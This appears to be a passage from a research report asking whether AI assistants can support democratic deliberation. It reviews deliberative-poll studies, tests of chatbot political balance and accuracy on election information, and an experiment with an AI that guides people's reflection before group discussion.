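Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, instead looked for the cause within a single large event. Europolis brought 348 people from across the European Union to Brussels in 2009 for three days on immigration and climate change. Another 729 people served as controls. About two months later, participants had moved 0.38 points further than controls towards welcoming immigrants, on a scale from 0 to 10, and 0.37 points further towards strong action on climate. They had also become more favourable to the European Union, which was not one of the topics. Spending three friendly days with people from other countries may have caused that last change without any weighing of reasons.

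Sanders tested five explanations:

1. People who accept such invitations may be easier to persuade, so Sanders weighted the sample to resemble the controls.
2. Participants may have changed their views because they learned more, which repeated quizzes could detect.
3. Better discussions may have changed more minds. Participants rated the discussion in their own groups.
4. People may have moved towards their group's average in order to fit in. If so, those who started furthest from it should have moved most.
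5. The briefing, the experts, the politicians or informal conversations may have persuaded them. Participants rated how useful each had been.

None of the five explanations accounted for the changes across all the attitudes. This is weak evidence that the parts don't matter, because Sanders had to rely on participants' own ratings for two of the explanations, and people may not know what persuaded them. The project could afford to code the discussions in only seven of the 25 groups.

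Participants answered the survey at recruitment, on arrival and when they left. On all four main measures of immigration and climate attitudes, slightly more than half of the change had already happened by the time they arrived. Support for strong climate action, for example, rose from 5.87 to 6.29 before the event began, and then to 6.65 by the end. Some of the early change may have come from the European election campaign, and this can't be checked against the controls because they were not surveyed at that point. Still, the pattern fits the Australian jury and New Haven airport cases, where people also changed their views before the formal discussion.

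The studies' real conflict is over the role of knowledge. In New Haven, the groups that learned most about revenue sharing also changed their opinions most, but in Europolis learning did not explain the changes. The most likely reason is again familiarity. Hardly anyone in New Haven had a settled opinion on revenue sharing, while most Europeans had already heard plenty about immigration, so a few more facts were unlikely to change their minds. If that's right, a good explanation from an assistant will affect opinions most on issues people know little about.

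### Group building

All these studies leave out how a group gets started, which was the most important design feature in the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues compared. They graded each forum's group building on five levels. At the third and most common level, organisers tell participants the rules of discussion. At the fourth, participants write the rules themselves, and they nearly always choose rules such as respecting each other and hearing each other out. The fifth adds mindfulness exercises meant to make participants more aware of their own reasoning.

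Each step up this scale was associated with a rise of about 0.08 in the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures how well a group's preferences fit its reasons. That is large compared with the average gain of 0.11 from deliberating. Longer events did no better than short ones.

Group building helped most on complex issues, meaning those with a broad remit, a lot of technical content or a wide geographical reach. Complexity generally held back improvement in the DRI, but not at the highest levels of group building. Niemeyer and colleagues suggest that people who trust each other spend less effort guessing at motives and can divide up the work of judging experts' claims.

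The best test comes from Uppsala, Sweden, where two groups deliberated and a third only answered the surveys. The first group was just briefed on the rules, while the second wrote rules as part of group building and also had mindfulness training. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) rose in both groups that deliberated, with a larger rise in the second, and did not rise in the third. The comparison can't show whether writing the rules or the mindfulness training caused the larger rise, because the second group did both.

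An assistant can state the rules of respectful discussion to one person and follow them itself, but it can't give that person the experience of agreeing on rules with opponents and then seeing the opponents keep to them.

### Power, votes and people with a stake

Niemeyer and colleagues graded each forum by its planned influence on policy and found that this had no overall effect on the DRI. They had doubted that people would think harder if their decision counted, because influence also gives participants a reason to act strategically. Forums with more influence tended to do better on simple issues, but the relationship reversed on the most complex ones, though the differences were statistically significant only between the forums with the most and the least influence. The climate sceptics who walked out of one forum had behaved strategically while decision-makers were in the room.

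A follow-up analysis in 2025 added three Swiss forums, for a total of 22 forums and 427 participants. The DRI rose significantly in 14 forums and fell significantly in one. The analysis looked for combinations of conditions associated with large gains, instead of estimating each condition's effect separately.

Ordinary citizens did well when the issue was simple and their decision was influential, as with a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. They also did well in forums of three days or more that had strong group building, little influence on policy and no vote. Longer forums therefore seem to help when a group has first learned to work together, which may be why length showed no benefit on its own.

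Gains were also small or absent when groups with a direct interest, such as landowners or government agencies, deliberated on something that would have a real effect on policy. The same was true when a short forum with little influence and no group building ended in a vote. In Valsamoggia, Italy, an improvised vote pushed participants into fixed positions when they might have kept exchanging reasons.

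These patterns are plausible, but 22 forums are very few for studying six yes-or-no conditions, which allow 64 combinations. Most of those combinations never occurred. Only two forums consisted of stakeholders. No forum combined a vote with strong group building, so we can't tell whether strong group building would make up for holding a vote. This matters for citizens' assemblies, which usually vote on their recommendations.

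### What people say and who moves

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied far more people, using online deliberative polls on a Stanford platform where software manages the speaking queue. Two of the polls, run with Meta, had control groups. The 2022 poll, on safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529.

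Goyal and colleagues asked whether people changed places when ranked by opinion, which they call opinion mixing, rather than whether they moved closer together. They measured it with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of people who keep their order minus the number who swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a tenant, a flat-hunter and a landlord rate a rent cap at 8, 5 and 2. If all three drop by one point, tau is 1, because the order is the same. If only the landlord moves, from 2 to 6, one of the three pairs has swapped and tau is 1/3.

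Tau was lower among deliberators than among controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. Disagreement itself increased on some questions and decreased on others. In 2022 the spread of opinion grew on 28 questions among the deliberators and on only two among the controls.

The mixing effect is very consistent, but small. In 2022 the typical tau was 0.25 for deliberators and 0.30 for controls, so about 38% of pairs swapped order with deliberation and 35% without it. Evidently, people give rather different answers when they take the same survey twice, even without deliberating. Goyal and colleagues read the extra mixing as a sign of real reconsideration. They may well be right, but there would also be more mixing if deliberation confused people and they answered more randomly.

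*Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 event held with 38 American colleges and universities, brought together 617 participants in 116 groups. To find out what changed participants' views, researchers had language models rate 6,232 statements on whether they supported the proposal, whether they gave examples or anecdotes as justification, and whether they added anything new.

Members' opinions shifted toward the views expressed in their group. When one group's statements were half a point more supportive than another's on a 0-to-2 scale, its members' opinions rose by about 0.8 points more on the 10-point scale. The opinions of members who said nothing on the topic also shifted, by about 0.6 points. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, but new arguments made no detectable difference.

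That pattern could arise because people respond to reasons or because they go along with the group, and the data fit a mixture of both. "Justification" here means an example or a story, so a vivid story about an unrepresentative eviction would score well. There was also no control group, and people who had already changed their minds after the briefing may have said so in the discussion. Looking at the members who stayed silent reduces this last problem but does not remove it.

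In a private chat, a person hears only from the assistant. If people's views shift towards the balance of what they hear, the assistant's own lean could influence them as much as a whole group's would, with no other members to offset it.

### What one assistant could supply

The table grades the human evidence for each condition. "Moderate" means at least one randomised experiment supports it, "suggestive" means comparisons between events support it, and "weak" means almost no studies have separated its effect from those of the other conditions. The grades for moderation and disagreement are based on studies of whole events and exclude experiments that vary either one directly. The last column applies to an assistant that works as intended.

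| Condition | Human evidence | Could one assistant supply it to one person? |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced information | Moderate. People learn from it when something holds them to the task, but in New Haven a briefing alone did little on revenue sharing. No study here varied the balance itself. | Yes, if its account is accurate and fair. |
| Reflection | Moderate. Minozzi and colleagues found gains from guided thinking alone, though smaller overall than from discussion. | Yes, by asking for reasons and putting trade-offs, as long as the person stays. |
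| Group norms | Suggestive. This was the strongest design feature in the 19 forums, with one controlled comparison in Uppsala. | No. Norms need other people who agree to them. |
| Moderation | Weak. Nearly every event had it, so there is little to compare. | Barely. It can keep one person on the topic, but has no turns to share out. |
| Disagreement | Suggestive. Like-minded groups in Colorado became more extreme, while mixed groups in deliberative polls generally did not. | In part. It can make the opposing case, but it isn't an opponent who has to live with the result. |
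| Access to experts | Weak. Farrar and colleagues could not separate experts from small-group discussion. | In part. It can explain what experts have written, but can't make rival experts answer each other. |
| Representative membership | Weak as a cause of better reasoning. Its main purpose is to let a small group stand for the public. | No. One user is not a cross-section of anything. |
| A stake in the outcome | Mixed. Influence seems to help on simple issues and may hinder on complex ones. | No. The stake has to come from a public body that is willing to listen. In the immigration experiment, participants knew that the senators would receive a report of their responses. |

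## Can an assistant provide balanced and accurate briefings?

Participants in a deliberative poll have good reason to trust their briefing, because people who disagree about the issue have already argued over the text. The briefing looks like the easiest part of a deliberative event for an assistant to supply, since people already ask chatbots to explain things and the explanations are usually clear. But clarity is a weaker reason to trust a briefing than review by people who disagree.

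### How organisers make a briefing

The organisers of a deliberative poll, usually with help from subject experts, draft a document that explains the issue, sets out the options and gives the main arguments for and against each. They send the draft to an advisory committee that includes people from opposing sides. For a poll on rent control, the committee might include representatives of a tenants' union and a landlords' association, a builder and a housing economist. The landlords' representative might object to the word "speculators", and the union's might ask why the draft has four statistics on building costs and none on evictions. The organisers revise the text until each side accepts it as a fair account of its own case.

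Each argument in one column has a reply in the other. For example, the argument that a rent cap lets a pensioner stay in their home might appear opposite the reply that the pensioner's children will then struggle to find a flat nearby.

Participants can't ask a booklet follow-up questions, so the small groups also question a panel of rival experts. If an economist claims that caps stop construction, the union's expert can object immediately, and every participant hears both.

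An assistant that writes briefings on demand has no such committee, and participants no longer share a text. Two members who disagree about the city's vacancy rate can check the same page of a booklet, but if each asks the assistant privately, they may get different figures. If the booklet is wrong, at least one of its 100 readers will probably notice, and the organisers can correct it for everyone.

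The user's wording also affects what an assistant writes. A member who types "why do rent caps fail?" will probably get a different briefing from one who types "how do rent caps protect tenants?", whereas both would get the same booklet.

### Four meanings of "balanced"

A member who calls a briefing balanced could mean any of four things, and a text can have three of them without the other.

| Property | What it requires | A rent-control briefing that lacks it |
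|---|---|---|
| Equal quality of help | Opposing sides get equally good answers to the same kind of request | A tenant who asks for the case for a cap gets a full page, and a landlord who asks for the case against gets three bullet points |
| Coverage | The text includes the positions that people reasonably hold | It argues well for a tight cap and for no cap, but omits a cap that exempts new buildings |
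| Accuracy | The facts are right, and the text reports the weight of the evidence | Both sides get equally polished arguments, built on a vacancy rate from five years ago |
| Neutral framing | The wording doesn't favour a side | Every figure is right, but the text calls the cap "tenant protection" throughout |

False balance arises when a writer gives two sides equal space on a question where the evidence is lopsided. Suppose 14 of 16 good studies find that strict rent caps reduce the number of flats for rent. A briefing with one paragraph on the 14 and one on the other two would look fair but leave readers thinking that researchers are evenly split. A briefing makes the opposite mistake if it moves from those 14 studies to "the evidence shows that rent control is a bad idea". That treats a value judgment as a finding, because a city could accept fewer flats in exchange for secure tenancies.

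A briefing can be both balanced and accurate if it pairs opposing arguments only where people disagree about values or the evidence is mixed, and otherwise reports what the studies found. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which questions belong in which group. In a deliberative poll, the advisory committee argues over this and decides.

### Testing for equal help

Developers mostly test for balance. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented method, called Paired Prompts. Testers send a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as "write a persuasive essay for a rent cap" and "write a persuasive essay against a rent cap". A second model compares the answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

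Anthropic tested models for even-handedness on 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, both later models.

The comparison between companies is shaky. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It acknowledges that these prompts can change the scores appreciably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the grading, although GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Models may agree so often partly because they overlook the same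 things. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one looked helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

The larger limitation for briefings is that the test scores pairs of answers, while a user sees only one. Two one-sided essays of equal quality would get full marks, so a score of 95% gives little idea of how balanced any single answer is. Anthropic separately counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views, and the best model, Opus 4.1, did so in 46% of its answers. That rate is reasonable when someone has asked for a persuasive essay.

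*Polistemics* (2026) comes closer to testing briefings. It measures how well models report the positions of German and Dutch political parties when the models have good, vague, contradictory or no information. With good information, the models treated German parties almost equally, with scores from 94% to 99%. With worse information, the gaps grew. The average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated party was 4.7 percentage points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen, a Chinese model. In the worst case, when information was missing, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke fell 28 points below its scores for the other parties.

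These gaps came mostly from models departing from the source or misjudging how much it could support, and outright partiality contributed little. A model that has no statement of the tenants' union's position may guess at it, and do so less accurately than for the landlords. Unequal treatment can therefore start as an accuracy problem, and giving the model better documents may do more to prevent it than adding instructions to be fair.

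### Covering the range of views

Researchers call the second property Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains the idea as showing several defensible perspectives instead of compressing them into one answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two formulas. If H is the set of views that people support and M is the set of views in the model's answer, then:

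- Coverage = the number of views in both M and H, divided by the number in H.
- Validity = the number of views in both M and H, divided by the number in M.

Suppose residents hold five positions on rents: no limit, a limit on yearly increases, a tight cap on all flats, a cap that exempts new buildings, and cash help for poor tenants instead of a cap. An assistant presents three of these, plus a proposal to abolish rent that nobody in the city supports. Its coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and its validity is 3/4, or 75%. If it then adds the two missing positions and four more that nobody holds, coverage rises to 100% but validity drops to 5/10, or 50%. Coverage alone is misleading because a model can raise it by listing every position it can generate, and readers will struggle to tell which views their neighbours hold.

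Both formulas depend on who draws up H. If the list comes from the city's two main parties, cash help may never appear on it. Existing tests draw on different sources. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) explains that OvertonBench relies on people's own judgments, while PluralEval extracts opinions from online discussions and uses a model to check which of those opinions an answer expresses. The first method costs more, but the second misses any opinion that was absent from the discussions.

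Covering a wide range of views can also conflict with neutrality. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between models' scores on OvertonBench and on political neutrality. A bland, middle-ground answer offends nobody but leaves out most people's views. In a briefing, that omission is worse than a little awkwardness, because members can't weigh an argument they have never seen.

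### Framing and the default answer

Most people will ask an assistant one question rather than send it a matched pair of prompts, so the slant that matters is the one in its default answer.

*IssueBench* (2025) measures issue bias, which is a model's tendency to take the same stance on an issue across many different requests. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing requests, all taken from real conversations with chatbots, to make 2,490,576 prompts. The test uses many wordings because a model that writes one essay in favour of rent control might argue against it if the request were worded differently. *IssueBench* doesn't treat every issue bias as a fault, since on some issues people would want a consistent stance.

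Recent tests have mostly found that assistants' default answers lean left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, did so in 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, so these figures probably exaggerate how one-sided normal answers are.

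The political lean persists in better conditions. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, took politically charged questions on 20 issues from the discussion site Reddit and had people from opposing groups rate the models' answers. Default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, but Grok's did not. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. Users trusted many models more after researchers prompted the models to be neutral.

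These results are compatible with high scores on Paired Prompts. A model can help a landlord and a tenant equally well when each asks for a speech, but favour the tenant when a third person asks an open question. OpenAI's own test separates some of these faults. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group that accuses chatbots of left-wing bias, OpenAI checks whether a model dismisses the user's view, mirrors or amplifies the user's tone, presents political opinions as its own, covers only one side of an issue, or declines to answer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed less bias than any of its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

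Some researchers think it is misguided to look for a neutral answer. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that every answer on a political topic takes some kind of position, and that refusing to answer does too, because inaction can also help one side. They add that bias also comes from the training text and from the people who rate a model's answers. A rent-control briefing shows the difficulty, because any description of the issue treats something as normal. Describing a cap as government interference in the market treats the market rent as normal, while describing an eviction as the loss of a home treats the tenancy as normal.

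Fisher and colleagues still think that neutrality is worth approximating, and Stray offers a workable way to do it. Stray counts an answer as neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it at high and similar rates. An answer that 80% of tenants and 78% of landlords approve of would count as neutral, but one that 95% of tenants and 40% of landlords approve of would not. On all 20 issues tested, some answers won high approval from both sides, even though the two sides disagreed strongly about the issue.

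This is close to what an advisory committee does, with a large sample of raters in place of a few delegates. As with a committee, both sides can approve a mistake that neither has noticed. But Stray's raters can only judge a sample of a model's answers, while a committee approves the exact text that participants will read.

### Whether people learn

The best evidence on learning comes from Britain. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people just after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their vote.

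They then ran an experiment with 1,147 people. Each participant rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the four topics, and rated the statements again. Some used a search engine, and others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral. The two topics each participant did not research served as a comparison.

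Researching a topic made people believe true statements more and false ones less, and it hardly mattered whether they used a chatbot or search. The estimated benefit of research was 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbot and search users was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range is wide compared with 0.26, so the experiment rules out a large difference between the tools but not a moderate one. Chatbot users also finished slightly faster, averaging 17.9 minutes against 19.8 for search users.

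Researching a topic also moved people towards progressive views, by about the same amount with either tool. In a second experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to agree with the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed what people learned compared with ordinary GPT-4o.

These results are encouraging but fairly narrow in scope. Participants had short sessions on four well-known topics, and the chatbots dated from 2024 and lacked the web search that most now have. They were compared with a person looking things up alone, but not with a vetted briefing, and an organiser would need that second comparison.

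*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) examined how features of chatbot conversations related to changes in users' political knowledge and in their confidence that they understood an issue. Users' engagement and their belief that they can understand and influence politics (political efficacy) mattered more than the explanations they got. This fits the earlier finding that people learn from a briefing when something keeps them on task. Measuring confidence separately from knowledge is also wise, because a fluent answer can make someone surer about an issue without teaching them anything about it.

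Asking people how much they learned is a poor substitute for testing them. Users of an experimental voting-advice chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) mostly agreed that they had gained understanding, with a median of 5 on a 7-point scale. But those who used chatbots daily had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain, and people who liked AI also reported larger gains. These users may have learned more, or they may only have liked the product more.

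### Errors in answers to voters

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports much less favorable results from a test on the 2026 US midterm elections, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Researchers put common questions from Google's search suggestions, word for word, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

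Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Voting questions asked in Spanish were also more likely to get a refusal, an error message or no answer than the same questions in English (32% compared with 14%).

McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) brought the test to a wide audience through the American broadcaster NPR. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) collects the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's answers there with those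 on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. OpenAI said ChatGPT is objective by default and complained about an experiment designed to elicit a particular response. That complaint seems to refer to a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, and it doesn't address wrong deadlines.

Anthropic's objection has some merit. On Claude's own website, a banner directs people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service, and those who follow the link can avoid relying on a wrong answer. In the company's April test, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, and Anthropic concluded that users consistently reach up-to-date information. Searching helps, but it isn't enough, because a model can find an old page or misread a current one.

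Other tests have produced different error rates, largely because they set different tasks and defined errors differently. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every American county. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri.

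None of this contradicts the British experiments. Luettgau and colleagues tested well-documented claims about national issues, which appear on thousands of pages and change slowly. A registration deadline depends on the state and the year, and may appear correctly on one official page and wrongly on ten others. People can also learn, on average, from a source that is sometimes wrong. None of the midterm tests gave the same questions to people using an ordinary search engine, so we can't tell from them whether voters would have done better without AI.

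A rent-control briefing needs both economic background and current local rules. An assistant will probably explain well why economists worry about housing supply, but it is more likely to get the city's current limit on increases or an ordinance's expiration date wrong. In Gardner's test, 5.1% of answers across all the election questions contained a clear factual error. At that rate, if 100 assembly members each asked ten questions, about 51 of the answers would contain a clear error, and usually only one member would see each of them.

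### Attaching an assistant to a vetted text

An organiser can use both the booklet and the assistant. The advisory committee can approve a text in the usual way, and an assistant can then explain it, translate it and answer questions from it. The results from *Polistemics* suggest that drawing on the approved text would also make the assistant's answers fairer, provided the text states every side's position fully.

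The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Sharoff (2026) points out two limits of this technique in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*. A model has learned from far more text than any booklet contains, and what it has learned can override the passages it is given. If the organiser forbids it to go beyond those passages, it can no longer draw ordinary inferences and becomes much less useful. For example, a member may ask how the proposed cap would affect a flat above a shop, which the committee never addressed, so the model would have to infer the answer.

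Simplifying text is valuable, but it carries the same risk to a lesser degree. Researchers in iDem, a European project that develops tools for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities, found that 92% to 96% of sentences in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. In one of Sharoff's examples, the original sentence gives life expectancy at birth in Scotland in 2018–20 as 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. In the simplified version, boys born there in those years could expect to live 77 years and girls 81. This is far easier to read, but it turns a statistic that assumes death rates will stay as they are into a forecast for particular babies.

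The committee could handle this by approving the plain version as well as the original, since both are fixed texts. Live answers are harder, because nobody can approve them in advance. But the organiser could post every question and answer, without names, where all members can read them, and have the committee check a sample each evening. Members would still ask in their own words and get a reply within seconds, and the landlords' association would again have a text to object to.

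## Can an assistant help people take opposing views seriously?

A briefing can print the landlords' case beside the tenants', but a tenant can skip the landlords' case or read it only to find weak points. Taking it seriously means being open to changing your mind, even if you end up not changing it. *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (Mercier and Landemore, 2012) includes this openness in its definition of deliberation. By that definition, someone who uses an opponent's arguments only to prepare rebuttals isn't deliberating.

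### How much disagreement helps a group

Esterling, Fung and Lee, in *How Much Disagreement is Good for Democratic Deliberation*, studied a 2007 event on health care reform in California. More than 2,000 people sat in groups of about ten, with varying levels of ideological difference. People were more satisfied with the discussion in groups that disagreed moderately than in groups that were like-minded or sharply divided. They suggest that people who all agree have no need to give reasons, while people who are too far apart stop listening to the reasons others give.

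*Disagreement and Deliberation* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2021) reports three Finnish experiments with 542 people, in which participants were generally satisfied however much their group disagreed. The exception was an experiment on nuclear power, where more disagreement went with slightly lower satisfaction. Those groups had to take a vote or write a joint statement, which may have made disagreement more uncomfortable.

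Both studies measured how people felt about the discussion, and people can enjoy a discussion without thinking hard about it. The studies do suggest that meeting opponents won't put people off a well-run event. In Grönlund and colleagues' third experiment, on the status of the Swedish language, every group was like-minded. Groups that talked freely became more extreme, but groups with a moderator and rules did not.

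### Why people reason badly alone

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others make. Their argumentative theory of reasoning explains confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. This habit helps people win arguments, even though it hinders them when they are looking for the truth.

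People are more demanding when they listen to arguments than when they make them, because they want to avoid accepting a bad one. Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, conclude that reasoning works best when people with different views both make arguments and judge each other's. A tenant thinking alone about rent control will probably list reasons for a cap, with no landlord to find fault with them. The theory predicts that both this tenant and a room full of tenants will end up surer of their original view.

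Stafford (2017), reviewing Mercier and Sperber's *The Enigma of Reason* for Times Higher Education, describes a well-known puzzle that fits the theory. Four cards show E, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong alone, but most get it right after discussing it in a small group.

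A group member who knows the answer to this puzzle can prove it to the others, but nobody can prove that a city should cap rents. Mercier and Landemore reply that political questions still have better and worse answers, and that results from studies of logic problems partly apply to them.

They also describe deliberation as requiring two people to examine each other's arguments. For example, a tenant argues that a rent cap would keep neighbours in their homes. A landlord who holds the opposite view examines that argument and answers that repairs would suffer, and the tenant then examines the answer. Two actors performing this exchange from memory would not be deliberating, because neither would be reasoning.

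### Imagining the other side

People can also deliberate privately, by imagining themselves in the position of others they have heard or read about and asking what those people would say about a proposal. Goodin sees this "deliberation within" as a way to extend deliberation to millions of people who can't all meet.

Klosko objects in *Democracy and Liberty* that this removes deliberation between people, the most distinctive element of deliberative democracy. *The Empathy Dilemma* (2022) also raises a practical difficulty about imagining the perspective of people of another race or gender. A homeowner who has never rented may try to imagine being a tenant and end up imagining being a homeowner with less money.

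Psychologists have tried to improve private thinking by asking people different questions. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, and this "illusion of explanatory depth" weakens when they try to explain a toilet or a combination lock step by step. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied this to policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After 198 Americans tried to explain how two policies worked, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale. Among those who rated their positions before and after, the average distance of those positions from the midpoint of the scale fell from 1.41 to 1.28. In a second experiment, people who listed reasons for their positions did not become more moderate.

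Replications have reproduced the drop in felt understanding but not the moderation. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three replications with 306, 405 and 343 people. As in the original research, explaining a policy made people less sure that they understood it, but it did not make their positions less extreme. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication from 2023, in which people who set out their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions.

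Asking people for their reasons doesn't seem to have much effect either. PoliSciData's *Why Asking Voters to Explain Their Views Doesn't Change Much* summarises a 2025 experiment in which the political scientist Jack Blumenau asked some British respondents to give reasons before stating their opinions on six issues. This made little difference to how consistent, stable or polarised the opinions were.

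But these were all fixed written prompts, and their failure doesn't settle whether a conversation with an assistant would work better.

### A seven-minute conversation before a discussion

The best test so far is *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It covers 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person read a short neutral primer on one of three policies and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

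The researchers randomly assigned participants to spend the next seven minutes in one of three ways:

- talking with an AI assistant about their own view of the policy (128 groups)
- writing about it alone, in answer to the questions that guided the AI conversation (132 groups)
- watching an unrelated YouTube video (131 groups).

Participants then discussed the policy by text chat for ten minutes, in groups of three who had all spent the seven minutes the same way. No AI took part in these chats. The researchers tried to put a supporter and an opponent in every group, but too many recruits agreed about broadcasting and facial recognition, so 88 groups had no opposing views.

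The assistant ran on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. It was instructed to help people state their view and the main consideration behind it, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and understand how opponents reason. It was not allowed to argue for or against the policy, try to make anyone less extreme, or praise, validate or criticise their stance. It could raise one competing consideration, but not a string of objections, which might make people defensive. Its replies were two or three sentences long. It had no web search, and if someone asked for a fact, it suggested something they could look up themselves.

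Suppose a member of the rent-control assembly writes that landlords will stop doing repairs if the city caps rents. A commercial chatbot will usually assess the claim, summarise some evidence and perhaps offer to draft a speech. The reflection assistant might ask how a cap would lead to fewer repairs, or how a tenant facing a large increase would see the matter. The member has to answer, and so weighs the claim and reaches a conclusion themselves. The riskiest step is the assistant's final summary of the member's view, which can include a reason they never quite gave. Li and colleagues say their results do not represent off-the-shelf models, which companies build to answer questions.

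### What happened in the discussions

The main outcome was each group's score on the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | All groups | Groups with opposing views | Groups without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation vs video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| AI conversation vs writing | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
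| Writing vs video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The AI conversation produced a modest gain. A *d* of 0.31 means about 62% of the groups that talked to the assistant scored above the median group that watched the video. Writing made no detectable difference overall, although it seemed to help the people who were already contributing best. The AI conversation raised scores across the whole range.

The gain appeared in groups whose members disagreed, as the argumentative theory predicts. But the estimate for one-sided groups is too imprecise to rule out an equally large gain there. Most of the one-sided groups were also discussing public broadcasting, so both the topic and the lack of disagreement may have affected the result.

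One participant shows what taking the other side seriously can look like. They strongly opposed live facial recognition on grounds of privacy and consent, and the assistant asked them how someone who put public safety first would reason about those concerns. In the group discussion, the participant granted that the technology could help the police catch criminals and find missing people, then explained why the privacy risks still mattered more. They rated their agreement with the policy 1 out of 7 at every stage. Li and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their finding, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

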